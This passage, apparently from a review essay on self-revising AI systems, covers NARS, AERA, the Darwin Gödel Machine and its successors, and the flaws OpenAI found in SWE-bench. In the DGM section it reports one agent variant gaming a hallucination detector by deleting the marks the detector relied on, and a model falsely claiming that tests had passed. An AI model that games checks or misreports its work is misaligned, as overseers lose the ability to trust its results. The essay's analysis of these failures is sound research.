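Induction raises a related problem, because the NARS formula ignores what proportion of a category the examples make up. Given "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black", each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, NARS infers "birds are black" with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45, even though few birds are ravens. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares NARS with Probabilistic Logic Networks, which does use such proportions, and describes induction without them as a significant challenge. But it also reports that the two systems often produce similar results when the proportions are very uncertain.

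Wang argues that a system with insufficient knowledge does not have these proportions and cannot rely on the usual assumptions of statistics. A confidence of 0.45 is also low enough that a few white swans would quickly correct the conclusion. This is a reasonable defence of induction, but NARS still makes some prior assumptions. Its expectation can be written as (w+ + k/2)/(w + k), which is the estimate of a Bayesian who begins as if k trials had already taken place and half had succeeded. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and admits that it is hard to say which value is best.

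NARS also has few demonstrations on large problems. The games above give it only a handful of possible observations or a small grid. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, so high scores on individual tasks are not his main aim, and the project has not pursued them. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to him, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role. Wang's definition gives no reason to expect the method to work on larger problems.

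Some recent work makes NARS easier to use. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a programming language for NARS agents. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates reasoning problems from ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, and builds a benchmark from the results. The benchmark keeps a problem only if ONA runs the translation and reaches the known correct answer. This removes faulty translations, but also every problem that ONA gets wrong. The benchmark can therefore test how well another program translates, but not how well ONA reasons.

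## AERA: small causal models kept or dropped by their predictions

In NARS, old evidence for a rule counts as much as new evidence, so a rule with a long record loses its standing slowly. AERA, a learning architecture from Reykjavik University and several European partners, also assumes that its knowledge and resources are insufficient, but it removes rules whose predictions keep failing. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a design for controlling machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. The name stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which means that the system builds and replaces its own parts, does so in pursuit of its internal goals, and keeps a record of its own operation that it can learn from.

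### A seed and many small models

AERA's hypothesis store begins with a small hand-written seed. The seed contains the commands the system can issue, some categories of sensory data, a few models and one or more drives, which are top-level goals or constraints. A drive such as "keep operating successfully" is too vague to confirm with any sensor, so the programmer adds a model that links it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. The system learns the rest, which may amount to thousands of models.

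A model is a hypothesis that one pattern leads to another. The system can use it in either direction. If the first pattern occurs, the system predicts the second. If the second is a goal, the system derives the first as a possible sub-goal. Suppose that, under one model, an object's new position equals its old position plus speed times elapsed time. For a ball at 3 metres moving at 2 metres per second, the system predicts a position of 4 metres after half a second. If the goal is to have the ball at 4 metres in half a second, the system can run the same model backwards to find the speed the ball needs.

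Models form chains when the output of one matches a pattern in another. The system can work backwards from a goal through several models until it reaches a command that a motor can carry out. Before committing to a sub-goal, the system simulates the consequences and drops the sub-goal if it would cause a more valuable goal to fail.

### How a model enters the store

AERA builds new models only when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. For every goal and prediction, it runs a small program called a pattern extractor, which collects recent inputs. When the failure or unexpected success occurs, the extractor discards inputs that existing models have already used and builds a candidate model from each one that remains. For example, a system with the goal of reaching Reykjavik University might board a yellow number 19 bus for some other reason and arrive there. If rain began just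 before the trip, the system may now have two candidate models, "the bus leads to the university" and "rain leads to the university".

Nivel and colleagues say that this is closer to guessing than to proving. The guesses follow the heuristic that earlier events cause later ones, and the system has to sort the good guesses from the bad by checking their later predictions. The extractor deletes any candidate whose prediction has no deadline, because the system could never score it.

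Discarding inputs already in use prevents the system from learning the same model twice. Read literally, however, the rule also prevents it from learning a second effect of the same cause. If the sight of a bus already triggers a model that predicts engine noise, the extractor would rule out the bus as an explanation for the arrival.

### How predictions change its score

Whenever a model makes a prediction, AERA creates a monitor that waits for the result. The model's reliability is

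reliability = e⁺/(e + 1),

where e is the number of predictions tested so far and e⁺ the number that came true. The extra 1 keeps a short record from looking too good.

| Correct predictions | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.82 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 |

AERA's reliability is the NARS frequency multiplied by the NARS confidence, with k set to 1. With no evidence, the NARS expectation is one half, but AERA's reliability is zero, so a new AERA model gains influence only by making correct predictions.

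When a prediction depends on a chain of models, its likelihood is the product of their reliabilities. Three models, each with a reliability of 0.82, give a likelihood of only 0.55, so the system tends to select short chains of well-tested models.

Each model in AERA makes its own prediction, so credit assignment is simpler than in a classifier system, where a reward has to be passed back through a sequence of rules. If a prediction fails, AERA also cancels every later prediction that relied on it, which presumably keeps the failure from counting against the models that made those later predictions.

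A good model can still lose points unfairly. If the monitor has found no evidence for or against a prediction by the deadline, it records a failure. But there may have been no evidence to find, or the system may have been too busy to process the evidence in time.

### How it acquires a condition

Nivel and colleagues use the bus example to show how a model that is too general becomes more specific. At first the model predicts that any bus goes to the university, whatever its colour, number or licence plate. The system then observes four yellow buses. Two number 19 buses with different plates go there, but a number 14 and a number 15 do not.

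After the two successes, the system adds a condition that favours the model for yellow number 19 buses with any plate. The condition scores 2/3. After the two failures, it adds an opposing condition for yellow buses with any number and any plate, which scores 2/5. The first condition's score also falls to 2/5, although that condition does not cover buses 14 and 15. Since a number 19 bus now matches both conditions, the system adds an exception that switches off the opposing condition for that number.

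Four observations have produced a few tangled rules, which the system can later simplify. When it plans a trip, it ignores the licence plate because the favourable condition allows any plate. If it reaches the university this way, the unexpected success leads it to build a new model that leaves out the plate.

The two buses that suggested the favourable condition also count as evidence for it, so the system uses the same data to write a hypothesis and to score it. This does limited damage because two successes give a score of only 0.67, and later buses will soon outweigh them. The four buses also don't show whether the colour matters, since all of them were yellow. If a red number 19 arrives, the model makes its prediction silently, so no other part of the system can act on it. If the red bus goes to the university, the system treats this as a surprise and can learn from it.

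### How it leaves

When a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA phases the model out. The model can then make only silent predictions, which the monitors still score. If its reliability rises above the threshold again, the model returns to normal use. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

Nivel and colleagues give no values for these thresholds. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.4. A model has made ten predictions, nine of them correct, when the bus company changes its routes. After five failures in a row, the model's reliability is 9/16, or 0.56, and the system phases it out. If the old route then returns, two correct silent predictions raise the reliability to 11/18, or 0.61, and the model is back in use. If the failures continue instead, the twelfth lowers the reliability to 9/23, or 0.39, and the system deletes the model.

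Silent prediction is a good defence against the hot stove effect, because a phased-out model's predictions are still tested after it stops influencing behaviour. This works only if the relevant events keep happening when the system no longer acts on the model. If nobody takes the number 19 any more, the system will get no evidence that the route goes to the university again.

A long record causes the same inertia as in NARS. A model that has been right 900 times out of 1,000 would need 500 failures in a row to fall below 0.6. Nivel and colleagues therefore decide whether to keep a model using a temporary score based on a fixed, smaller number of observations. If the record shrinks to nine out of ten before the failures begin, five failures are again enough. They do not explain how new results enter the shortened record. If the system scaled down the whole record each time, the proportion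 of successes would stay the same, and the system would be almost as slow to drop the model.

A companion report by the same group, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), describes a different rule. The system scores each model by its plain success rate and classes it as strong once it has enough evidence and a high enough rate. When a strong model starts to fail, the system treats this as a change of context. It deactivates the model without lowering its score and reactivates it if its silent predictions improve. This suits a world that switches between a few conditions, such as weekday and weekend bus timetables. But if the change is permanent, the system will never delete the old model because of failed predictions alone.

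### What keeps the store stable

A system that constantly adds and removes its own code could easily damage itself. AERA guards against this partly by keeping each model small, which Thórisson calls "peewee granularity". Replacing a small model disturbs the system less than replacing a large block of code, and small models are easier for other parts of the system to reuse. EURISKO improved for a similar reason after Lenat split its long heuristics into short pieces.

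Nivel and colleagues argue that adding or removing a model is always permissible. A new model starts with low reliability, so established models usually take precedence. AERA removes a model only after it has performed badly, and by then the failures will have prompted the system to build replacements. They contrast this with the Gödel machine, which needs proofs.

The argument is convincing when the store already has a good model for the situation. Otherwise, a new model has no established rival and may guide behaviour before many of its predictions have been tested. Even a small model could do serious harm by connecting a goal to a dangerous command. AERA's simulations can reject such a command if another model predicts the danger, but not if the danger is also new to the system.

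Limits on attention also slow the growth of the store. The system treats every operation as a job, with a priority based on how urgent and likely its input is and how useful the model has been for current goals. When the computer is overloaded, the system delays or drops low-priority jobs. It can also raise the two thresholds so that fewer models remain active, or delete the models that have gone unused the longest.

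The system also builds fewer models for things it already predicts well. For each class of predictions, it compares the current success rate with the best rate so far. If the rate has fallen from 95 to 80 percent, the 15-point drop gives it a reason to look for new models. This saves effort, but the system would neglect a class of predictions that slowly climbed to 50 percent and stayed there, because its success rate has never been higher.

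### Motivations that the system may not rewrite

AERA cannot rewrite its executive, the fixed program that runs and schedules the models. Nivel and colleagues also prevent it from rewriting how it manages its motivations, because such changes might allow it to break constraints its designers imposed. A delivery robot, for example, could deliver more parcels by deleting its rule against driving on the pavement. AERA had this protection from the start, whereas Lenat added protected code to EURISKO only after heuristics had exploited the lack of it.

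An overloaded AERA system might give a rule less weight without rewriting it. Drives can express constraints, and Nivel and colleagues list lowering the priority of some drives as one remedy for an overloaded computer. Either the system itself or a second system supervising it may do this. In the companion report, developers set the priorities of drives, so they could protect the important ones. The dialogue experiments did not use this form of self-control.

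Even a fully protected drive does not guarantee good behaviour. In its section on open problems, the companion report says that the system makes its best effort but may fail to reach its goals or violate its constraints. Nivel and colleagues call this a severe limitation for critical applications. A protected drive can also be defined by the wrong measure. In the dialogue experiments, "pleasing the interviewer" meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask another question, which can happen without the interviewer being pleased.

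AERA's behaviour is also not deterministic. Given the same situation and goals, the system will probably act differently the second time because it may have learned something in between. Nivel and colleagues therefore restrict the architecture to tasks that do not require strict determinism. They still expect it to achieve its goals reliably, even if it does so in different ways. That standard is reasonable for tidying a room but poor for a machine whose permitted movements someone has to approve in advance.

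### Learning to conduct an interview

To test the architecture, Nivel and colleagues had an AERA system watch two people talk in a simulated videoconference. Each person saw the other as an animated figure across a table with objects on it. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and separate software recognised their words and measured the pitch of their voices. The system had to learn both roles, interviewer and interviewee.

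| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Moving coloured cubes and spheres | Discussing how to recycle six objects |
| Language | A few fixed sentence patterns | 100 words, no grammar supplied |
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The seed contained commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with models of what these commands do. In the first experiment, the system learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it. It also learned to use a pointing gesture to work out where "there" was, and took "it" to mean the object that had most of the system's attention at the time.

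The second experiment used longer sentences, such as comparisons of the energy needed to recycle glass and aluminium. After observing people, the system held interviews with one of them, both as interviewer and as interviewee, with tens of minutes recorded in each role. It asked and answered questions, took turns speaking, and pointed at or picked up objects as it talked.

The best evidence that AERA had learned more than a sequence of actions was how it handled a time limit. It had watched an interviewer interrupt the other person when time was running out. Later, when AERA was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which AERA had never seen anyone do. AERA predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted the human.

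To judge the results, Nivel and colleagues inspected the videos and used a statistical method to find sequences of events with similar timing. The most common patterns, such as a question followed by an answer, were much the same with and without the machine. The more complex patterns were richer between two humans, because the system had learned a simpler version of their behaviour.

Making zero errors is a strong result, but the system's true error rate could still be above zero. At the rate the system observed, half an hour of conversation contains about 200 turns. If turns are independent, a system that makes a mistake in 1.5 percent of them would still complete 200 without one about 5 percent of the time. The team also kept the system watching until it accurately predicted all the main types of event, so the observation times show how long learning took when it succeeded, but provide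 little evidence of how often it fails.

The people in the experiments were two of the system's developers. Nivel and colleagues think the skills would carry over to other people because the conversations were unscripted, but they report no tests with strangers, on a different subject, or with questions whose answers the system had never heard. They also report no independent judges and no comparison with another learning method.

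The experiments tested learning much more than revision, which is the most important gap for a self-revising store. Nivel and colleagues do not report how many models the system built, phased out or deleted. They also did not change the rules of the interview halfway through to test whether the system would drop models that had become wrong. The results are good evidence that an AERA system can build a useful store, but weak evidence that the scoring and deletion rules keep the store accurate over time.

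AERA's seed also contributed to its results. By the companion report's count, an earlier prototype learned 16 models and states and was given 5 by hand, so 76 percent were learned. But the programmers also had to write 8 of the 16 into the prototype by hand, because its speech programs referred to them by name. Counting those 8 as supplied lowers the learned share to 38 percent.

### Prediction and causation

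AERA's models are meant to capture causes, but their reliability is measured by how well they predict, and a model that predicts well may be useless for planning. For example, the model "a falling barometer leads to rain" would score well because the barometer does fall before rain. But a system that reasoned backwards through this model from the goal of rain would plan to push the barometer's needle down, which wouldn't cause rain.

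Acting on the model would expose the mistake. If the system lowers the needle, the model predicts rain, and its reliability drops when the sky stays clear. A learned condition might then restrict the model to cases where nobody has touched the needle. However, the system will discover this only if it happens to have rain as a goal. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that it has no curiosity, cannot design experiments and has difficulty with hidden causes. In the prototype, the team had tried "motor babbling", in which the system issues random commands to see what they do, but they excluded it from the dialogue experiments because it relied on hand-written goals.

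### Testing changes on the side

*Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018) proposes a more careful way to revise the store, dividing it into a working set of models and an experimental set. Whenever the system uses a working model, it creates a variation in the experimental set. If the model's prediction was right, the variation applies more widely, and if it was wrong, the system tries to split the model into two that apply in different situations. The system can also compress a chain of models into one to save computing time.

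As new events occur, the system checks what the variation would have predicted. When splitting a model, it accepts the change only if the new version predicts correctly wherever the old one did, and also somewhere the old one was wrong. A more general model must also not interfere with good models that cover neighbouring situations. This improves on the bus example because the system judges the variation by events that played no part in creating it.

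Thórisson and Talbot argue that a series of such changes will steadily improve the store. That would follow if the system could check every situation, but it can check only those that have occurred. They also point out that many causes in a complex world are invisible, so even a deterministic process can look random. A worse model can then pass the test by luck, and a better one can fail because of a single unlucky result. The test also works better for predictions than for plans, because the system can compare a prediction it did not use with what happened, but it cannot observe the result of an action it did not take.

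### Tests set by a teacher

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) propose that a teacher control what such a system experiences. They argue that research on self-improvement has concentrated on whether a system can prove that a change is safe, and has neglected where good changes come from. Their system would make small changes in response to experience, and its designers would guide its growth through education. The teacher would test how well the system has understood the material before relying on the system.

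This moves part of the evaluator outside the system, where no model can edit it. But a teacher can set only a limited number of tests, and a system that keeps learning may change after passing them. The teacher would have to retest the system after it changed, and would need a way to decide how much change invalidates an old result.

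## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors: agents that rewrite their own code and keep what scores well

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses programming tests to decide which versions of itself to develop further. Retesting a system after every change requires many tests, and programming has a large supply because a computer can check automatically whether a repaired program works. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, present the system as a practical alternative to the proof-based Gödel machine. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help, so the DGM makes the change, runs a benchmark and records the score.

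The hypothesis store is an archive of complete coding agents. Each agent is a Python program that gives a programming problem to a language model and carries out the commands the model sends back. The agents all use the same language model but differ in the code around it, which determines, for example, what tools the model can use and how many attempts the agent makes.

### One round of self-modification

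The archive starts with a single agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The probability of choosing an agent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of benchmark tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose it. Even a childless agent at 20 percent keeps a weight of 0.05.

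A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent implements the request in its own code, which produces the child.

The child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In the main experiment, the system tested only the most promising agents on a further 140 tasks. The system archives every child that runs and can still edit code, which about 51 percent of children did. It keeps even those that score worse than their parents, but a low score makes an agent less likely to have children.

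A parent and its child differ by one modification and attempt the same tasks, so a higher score can't come from an easier environment, as it could in the success-story algorithm. The DGM's scores are still noisy. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

The agents cannot change the language model, the benchmark's tests, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions that o1 follows. Zhang and colleagues kept the selection procedure fixed because searching for a better one could have required far more computing. They also ran all agents in sandboxes, which limit what a program can do to the rest of the computer.

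### Results, controls and cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from bug reports in open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent must change the project's code to pass tests it can't see. Polyglot contains exercises in six programming languages. Most of the exercises require the agent to write a solution in a single file.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on a subset of SWE-bench Verified and from 14 to 38 percent on 50 Polyglot tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the rise was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, probably in part because the best agent was selected for its score on those 50 tasks.

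Many of the changes were ordinary engineering improvements. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific text, so they no longer had to overwrite a whole file to fix one line. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and use a language model to choose the best one.

Three controls show which parts of the design mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
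|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the DGM's 30-point gain did not require agents that got better at modifying code. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents also make better changes. In the full system, 51 percent of the child agents worked, compared with 32.5 percent in this control. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM on Polyglot, where scores averaged 40.7 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no repeated runs on SWE-bench, so the size of the 11-point difference is uncertain.

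The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while the second and fourth versions in the table cost about $10,000 each. The comparison gave each method the same number of rounds but not the same budget. More rounds might have helped the version with a fixed modifier, although its progress had slowed early.

### The archive as protection against dead ends

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A system that always continued from its best agent would have abandoned both. The archive protects against this because a low-scoring agent can still have children that build on its change.

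The archive also protects against keeping a bad change. In a version of the DGM that kept only the latest working agent, one bad change became the starting point for everything after it. That version gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The success-story algorithm solves the same problem by undoing changes, whereas the DGM keeps the older agent in the archive, where it can start another branch while the newer one continues.

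### Do the improvements carry over?

The search used the same SWE-bench tasks to diagnose failures and to score the child agents. The o1 model's input included the hidden tests, so the changes it suggested could in principle have been fitted to particular answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and modifications and found no sign of this, but a test on held-out tasks is stronger evidence.

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. That is almost as high as the score of the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

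Results with other language models were also mixed. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent raised the score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with o3-mini. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini hardly helped the Claude models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3 percent, compared with 32.0 for the starting agent. Switching the starting agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score slightly more than the DGM's search had.

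### The tool-hallucination experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the DGM to correct a fault in how its language model used tools. When the record of a task grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 rounds, scoring agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this fault and averaging the scores over three SWE-bench tasks.

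The agent's code added special marks to a record whenever the model really used a tool, and the detector looked for imitations of those marks in the model's own text. An agent called node 96 scored 1.67 and reduced the fault without cheating. The changes leading to it had improved the logging and then tried ways of dealing with false reports, such as deleting them from the model's output.

Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the marks, against its instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying fault remained. This is reward hacking, and it resembles what H59 did in EURISKO when it edited the record the program used to assign credit.

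The agents could not see the scoring functions while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no counts. Hiding the functions did not prevent cheating, because the agent's editable code produced the evidence that the functions used. Protected code needs to produce that evidence as well as calculate the score. The archive did not prevent the cheating either, but it preserved the modification, so people could read what node 114 had done.

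### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Several later systems use the same general approach. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) groups the DGM with SICA, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Group-Evolving Agents, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is another example. Live-SWE-Agent, which Ren and colleagues place in the same line of research, changes its tools while working on a task.

The DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants once the search had finished. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA, which always modifies its best agent so far. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27. An agent's score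 is therefore a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) scores an agent by the share of tests passed by its whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. For example, if an agent and its two children have each taken 20 tests, the agent's score is the share of those 60 tests that the three of them passed.

| | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Whole clade |
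|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 10 of 40 | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 60 (52%) |

Agent A has the better score, but HGM is more likely to modify B again. For each clade, HGM draws a random value from the range of success rates that are plausible given its test results, then modifies the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its agent can still be chosen. As the budget runs out, the draws move closer to the observed percentages.

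HGM also separates testing from modification. The DGM tests each new agent immediately, often on 60 tasks. HGM assigns one task at a time to whichever agent looks worth testing, and it creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. With a budget of 800 tests, HGM can examine about 55 agents, while giving each agent 60 tests would cover only about 13.

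### How much better is the clade measure?

The correlation between HGM's measure and the best later score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant. Both correlations give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. The comparison is also inexact because each method's predictions were about the agents in its own archive. HGM's measure has an advantage only once an agent has descendants, because until then it is the same as the agent's own score.

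Wang and colleagues then gave each method 800 tests and the same starting agent.

| | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM leads the DGM on SWE-bench by two tasks out of 60, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs of this comparison. HGM's savings in computing time are much larger, but some come from modifying and testing many agents in parallel, so they don't show that the clade measure alone is better.

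In a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, HGM improved an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The evolved agent was then tested on 207 problems from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite that were not used in the search. It scored 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the starting agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent using the same model. That is about 11 more problems solved than the starting agent and one more than SWE-agent. Wang and colleagues describe HGM's results as human-level, meaning that the agent matches the best verified human-designed agents. They did not compare it with human programmers.

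They also prove that knowing an agent's true clade potential would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. HGM only estimates that potential, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its choices are optimal.

The clade measure shares a weakness with the success-story algorithm, because an ancestor also receives credit when a descendant improves for an unrelated reason.

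### Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM also depends on programming because its agents improve themselves by writing code, so an agent that gets better at the coding benchmark may also get better at modifying itself. Learning to write better poems would not give an agent this advantage. The fixed instructions for diagnosing failures are also specific to coding.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this limitation. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that works on the problem, and a meta agent that changes both the task agent's code and its own. The meta agent has access to the archive, earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. The system otherwise keeps the DGM's archive and search.

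Hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the original DGM's. Zhang and colleagues also tested them on two tasks outside ordinary coding assistance. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robot reward design, it writes a formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot for the movements it should learn. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs. A perfect score in paper review is 1.

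| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The starting score of zero in paper review is misleading because that agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time, so much of the rise to 0.71 may come from learning how to submit an answer. The full system did better than the hand-adapted DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that hyperagents can do about as well without someone rewriting the improvement instructions for each subject.

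In the robot task, the agents designed rewards for walking forward during the search. The held-out test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, so repeating a learned answer was not enough. Hyperagents almost always designed rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often designed rewards that only made it stand tall.

### Can a better improvement procedure be reused?

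To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from the two earlier tasks to the new task of grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0, while complete hyperagents from the earlier runs achieved 0.63. Moving only the meta agent produced a gain of 0.62, and moving only the task agent produced 0.10.

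This is the best evidence that the improvement procedure itself got better. EURISKO never made a useful change to its control loop. Scores on the new task also started at zero because of the answer format, so part of the gain again comes from fixing the format. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 rounds and left the meta agent editable, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have sped up progress, but it didn't clearly improve the final result.

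Some hyperagents added code to record scores across generations and a memory to store conclusions about past changes. These records let the meta agent compare several generations before making another change. According to one entry, generation 66 had accepted 94 percent of papers because the previous revision had overcorrected for an agent that was too harsh. The next revision introduced explicit thresholds for rejection.

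In the main experiments, the hyperagents still couldn't change the language model, the set of tasks, the evaluation procedure or the rule for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues also kept the held-out tests hidden from both parts of the agent. They describe a preliminary trial in which the system could improve parent selection, but say that keeping the outer procedure fixed makes experiments safer and more stable. They acknowledge that agents can still game the training score when the held-out tests are hidden, and that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

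### When the benchmark is wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark, which the company had released in 2024. OpenAI chose 138 of the 500 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

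The most common fault, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that required the solution to be written in one particular way. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered only one of three bugs, but the tests required the agent to fix all three.

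Such a test can distort both the changes proposed for an agent and the DGM's choice of which agents to build on. Suppose an agent repairs a bug correctly and fails only because of a function's name. Its score falls, and o1 uses the false failure to choose the agent's next improvement. It may then propose a change that solves no real problem. If that change happens to help the agent guess details the tests require, its score rises and the system becomes more likely to build on it. Over many rounds, the archive could drift towards agents that fit the tests better without making better repairs.

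OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 percent of the full set, though the 362 unaudited problems may contain more. The DGM's improvement could still be real, because a problem that no agent can pass lowers the scores of parent and child equally. Even if all 82 were impossible, an agent could still reach 83.6 percent, well above the DGM's 50. The evolved agent's success on Polyglot, which has different tests, is further evidence that the improvement was real.

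Small differences in score are less reliable, because one or two faulty tests could create or hide HGM's two-task lead over the DGM. The scores also don't measure the share of real programming problems an agent can solve.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the original repairs in training, which raises scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce details of the repair for at least one problem. The three examples that OpenAI prints are all among the DGM's test problems. However, the DGM used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these examples do not prove that its model knew the answers. Prior knowledge alone cannot explain a rise in score when parent and child agents use the same model, although new tools or extra attempts might help the model use what it remembers.

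OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The company later also found serious problems in about 30 percent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

If someone corrects a benchmark, researchers can retest every agent in an archive, including those the faulty tests had scored too low. A system that deletes its low scorers could have lost some of those agents. But the low scores may also have kept agents in the archive from producing descendants, and researchers would have to resume the search to learn how those descendants would have performed.

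## Language-model agents that write down their own lessons

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves agents by rewriting their code, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper method leaves the code alone and has the language model write down what worked and what failed after a task. The model sees these lessons when it attempts a later task. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Ren and colleagues describe changes to an agent's prompts, memory and tools as typically faster than changes to the weights and easier to reverse.

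Suppose an agent tries to pay a bill before logging in to the payment service, and the payment fails. The agent writes the note "log in before sending a payment" and stores it. The note is a hypothesis that later payments test. Because the note is ordinary text, a person can read, correct or delete it.

An agent can include a short notebook in every prompt, but when the notebook is long it has to search for relevant entries. Most systems search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how similar two embeddings are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The agent uses it to compare the new task with its stored entries and retrieves the few most similar ones.

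### Three roles and a list of bullets

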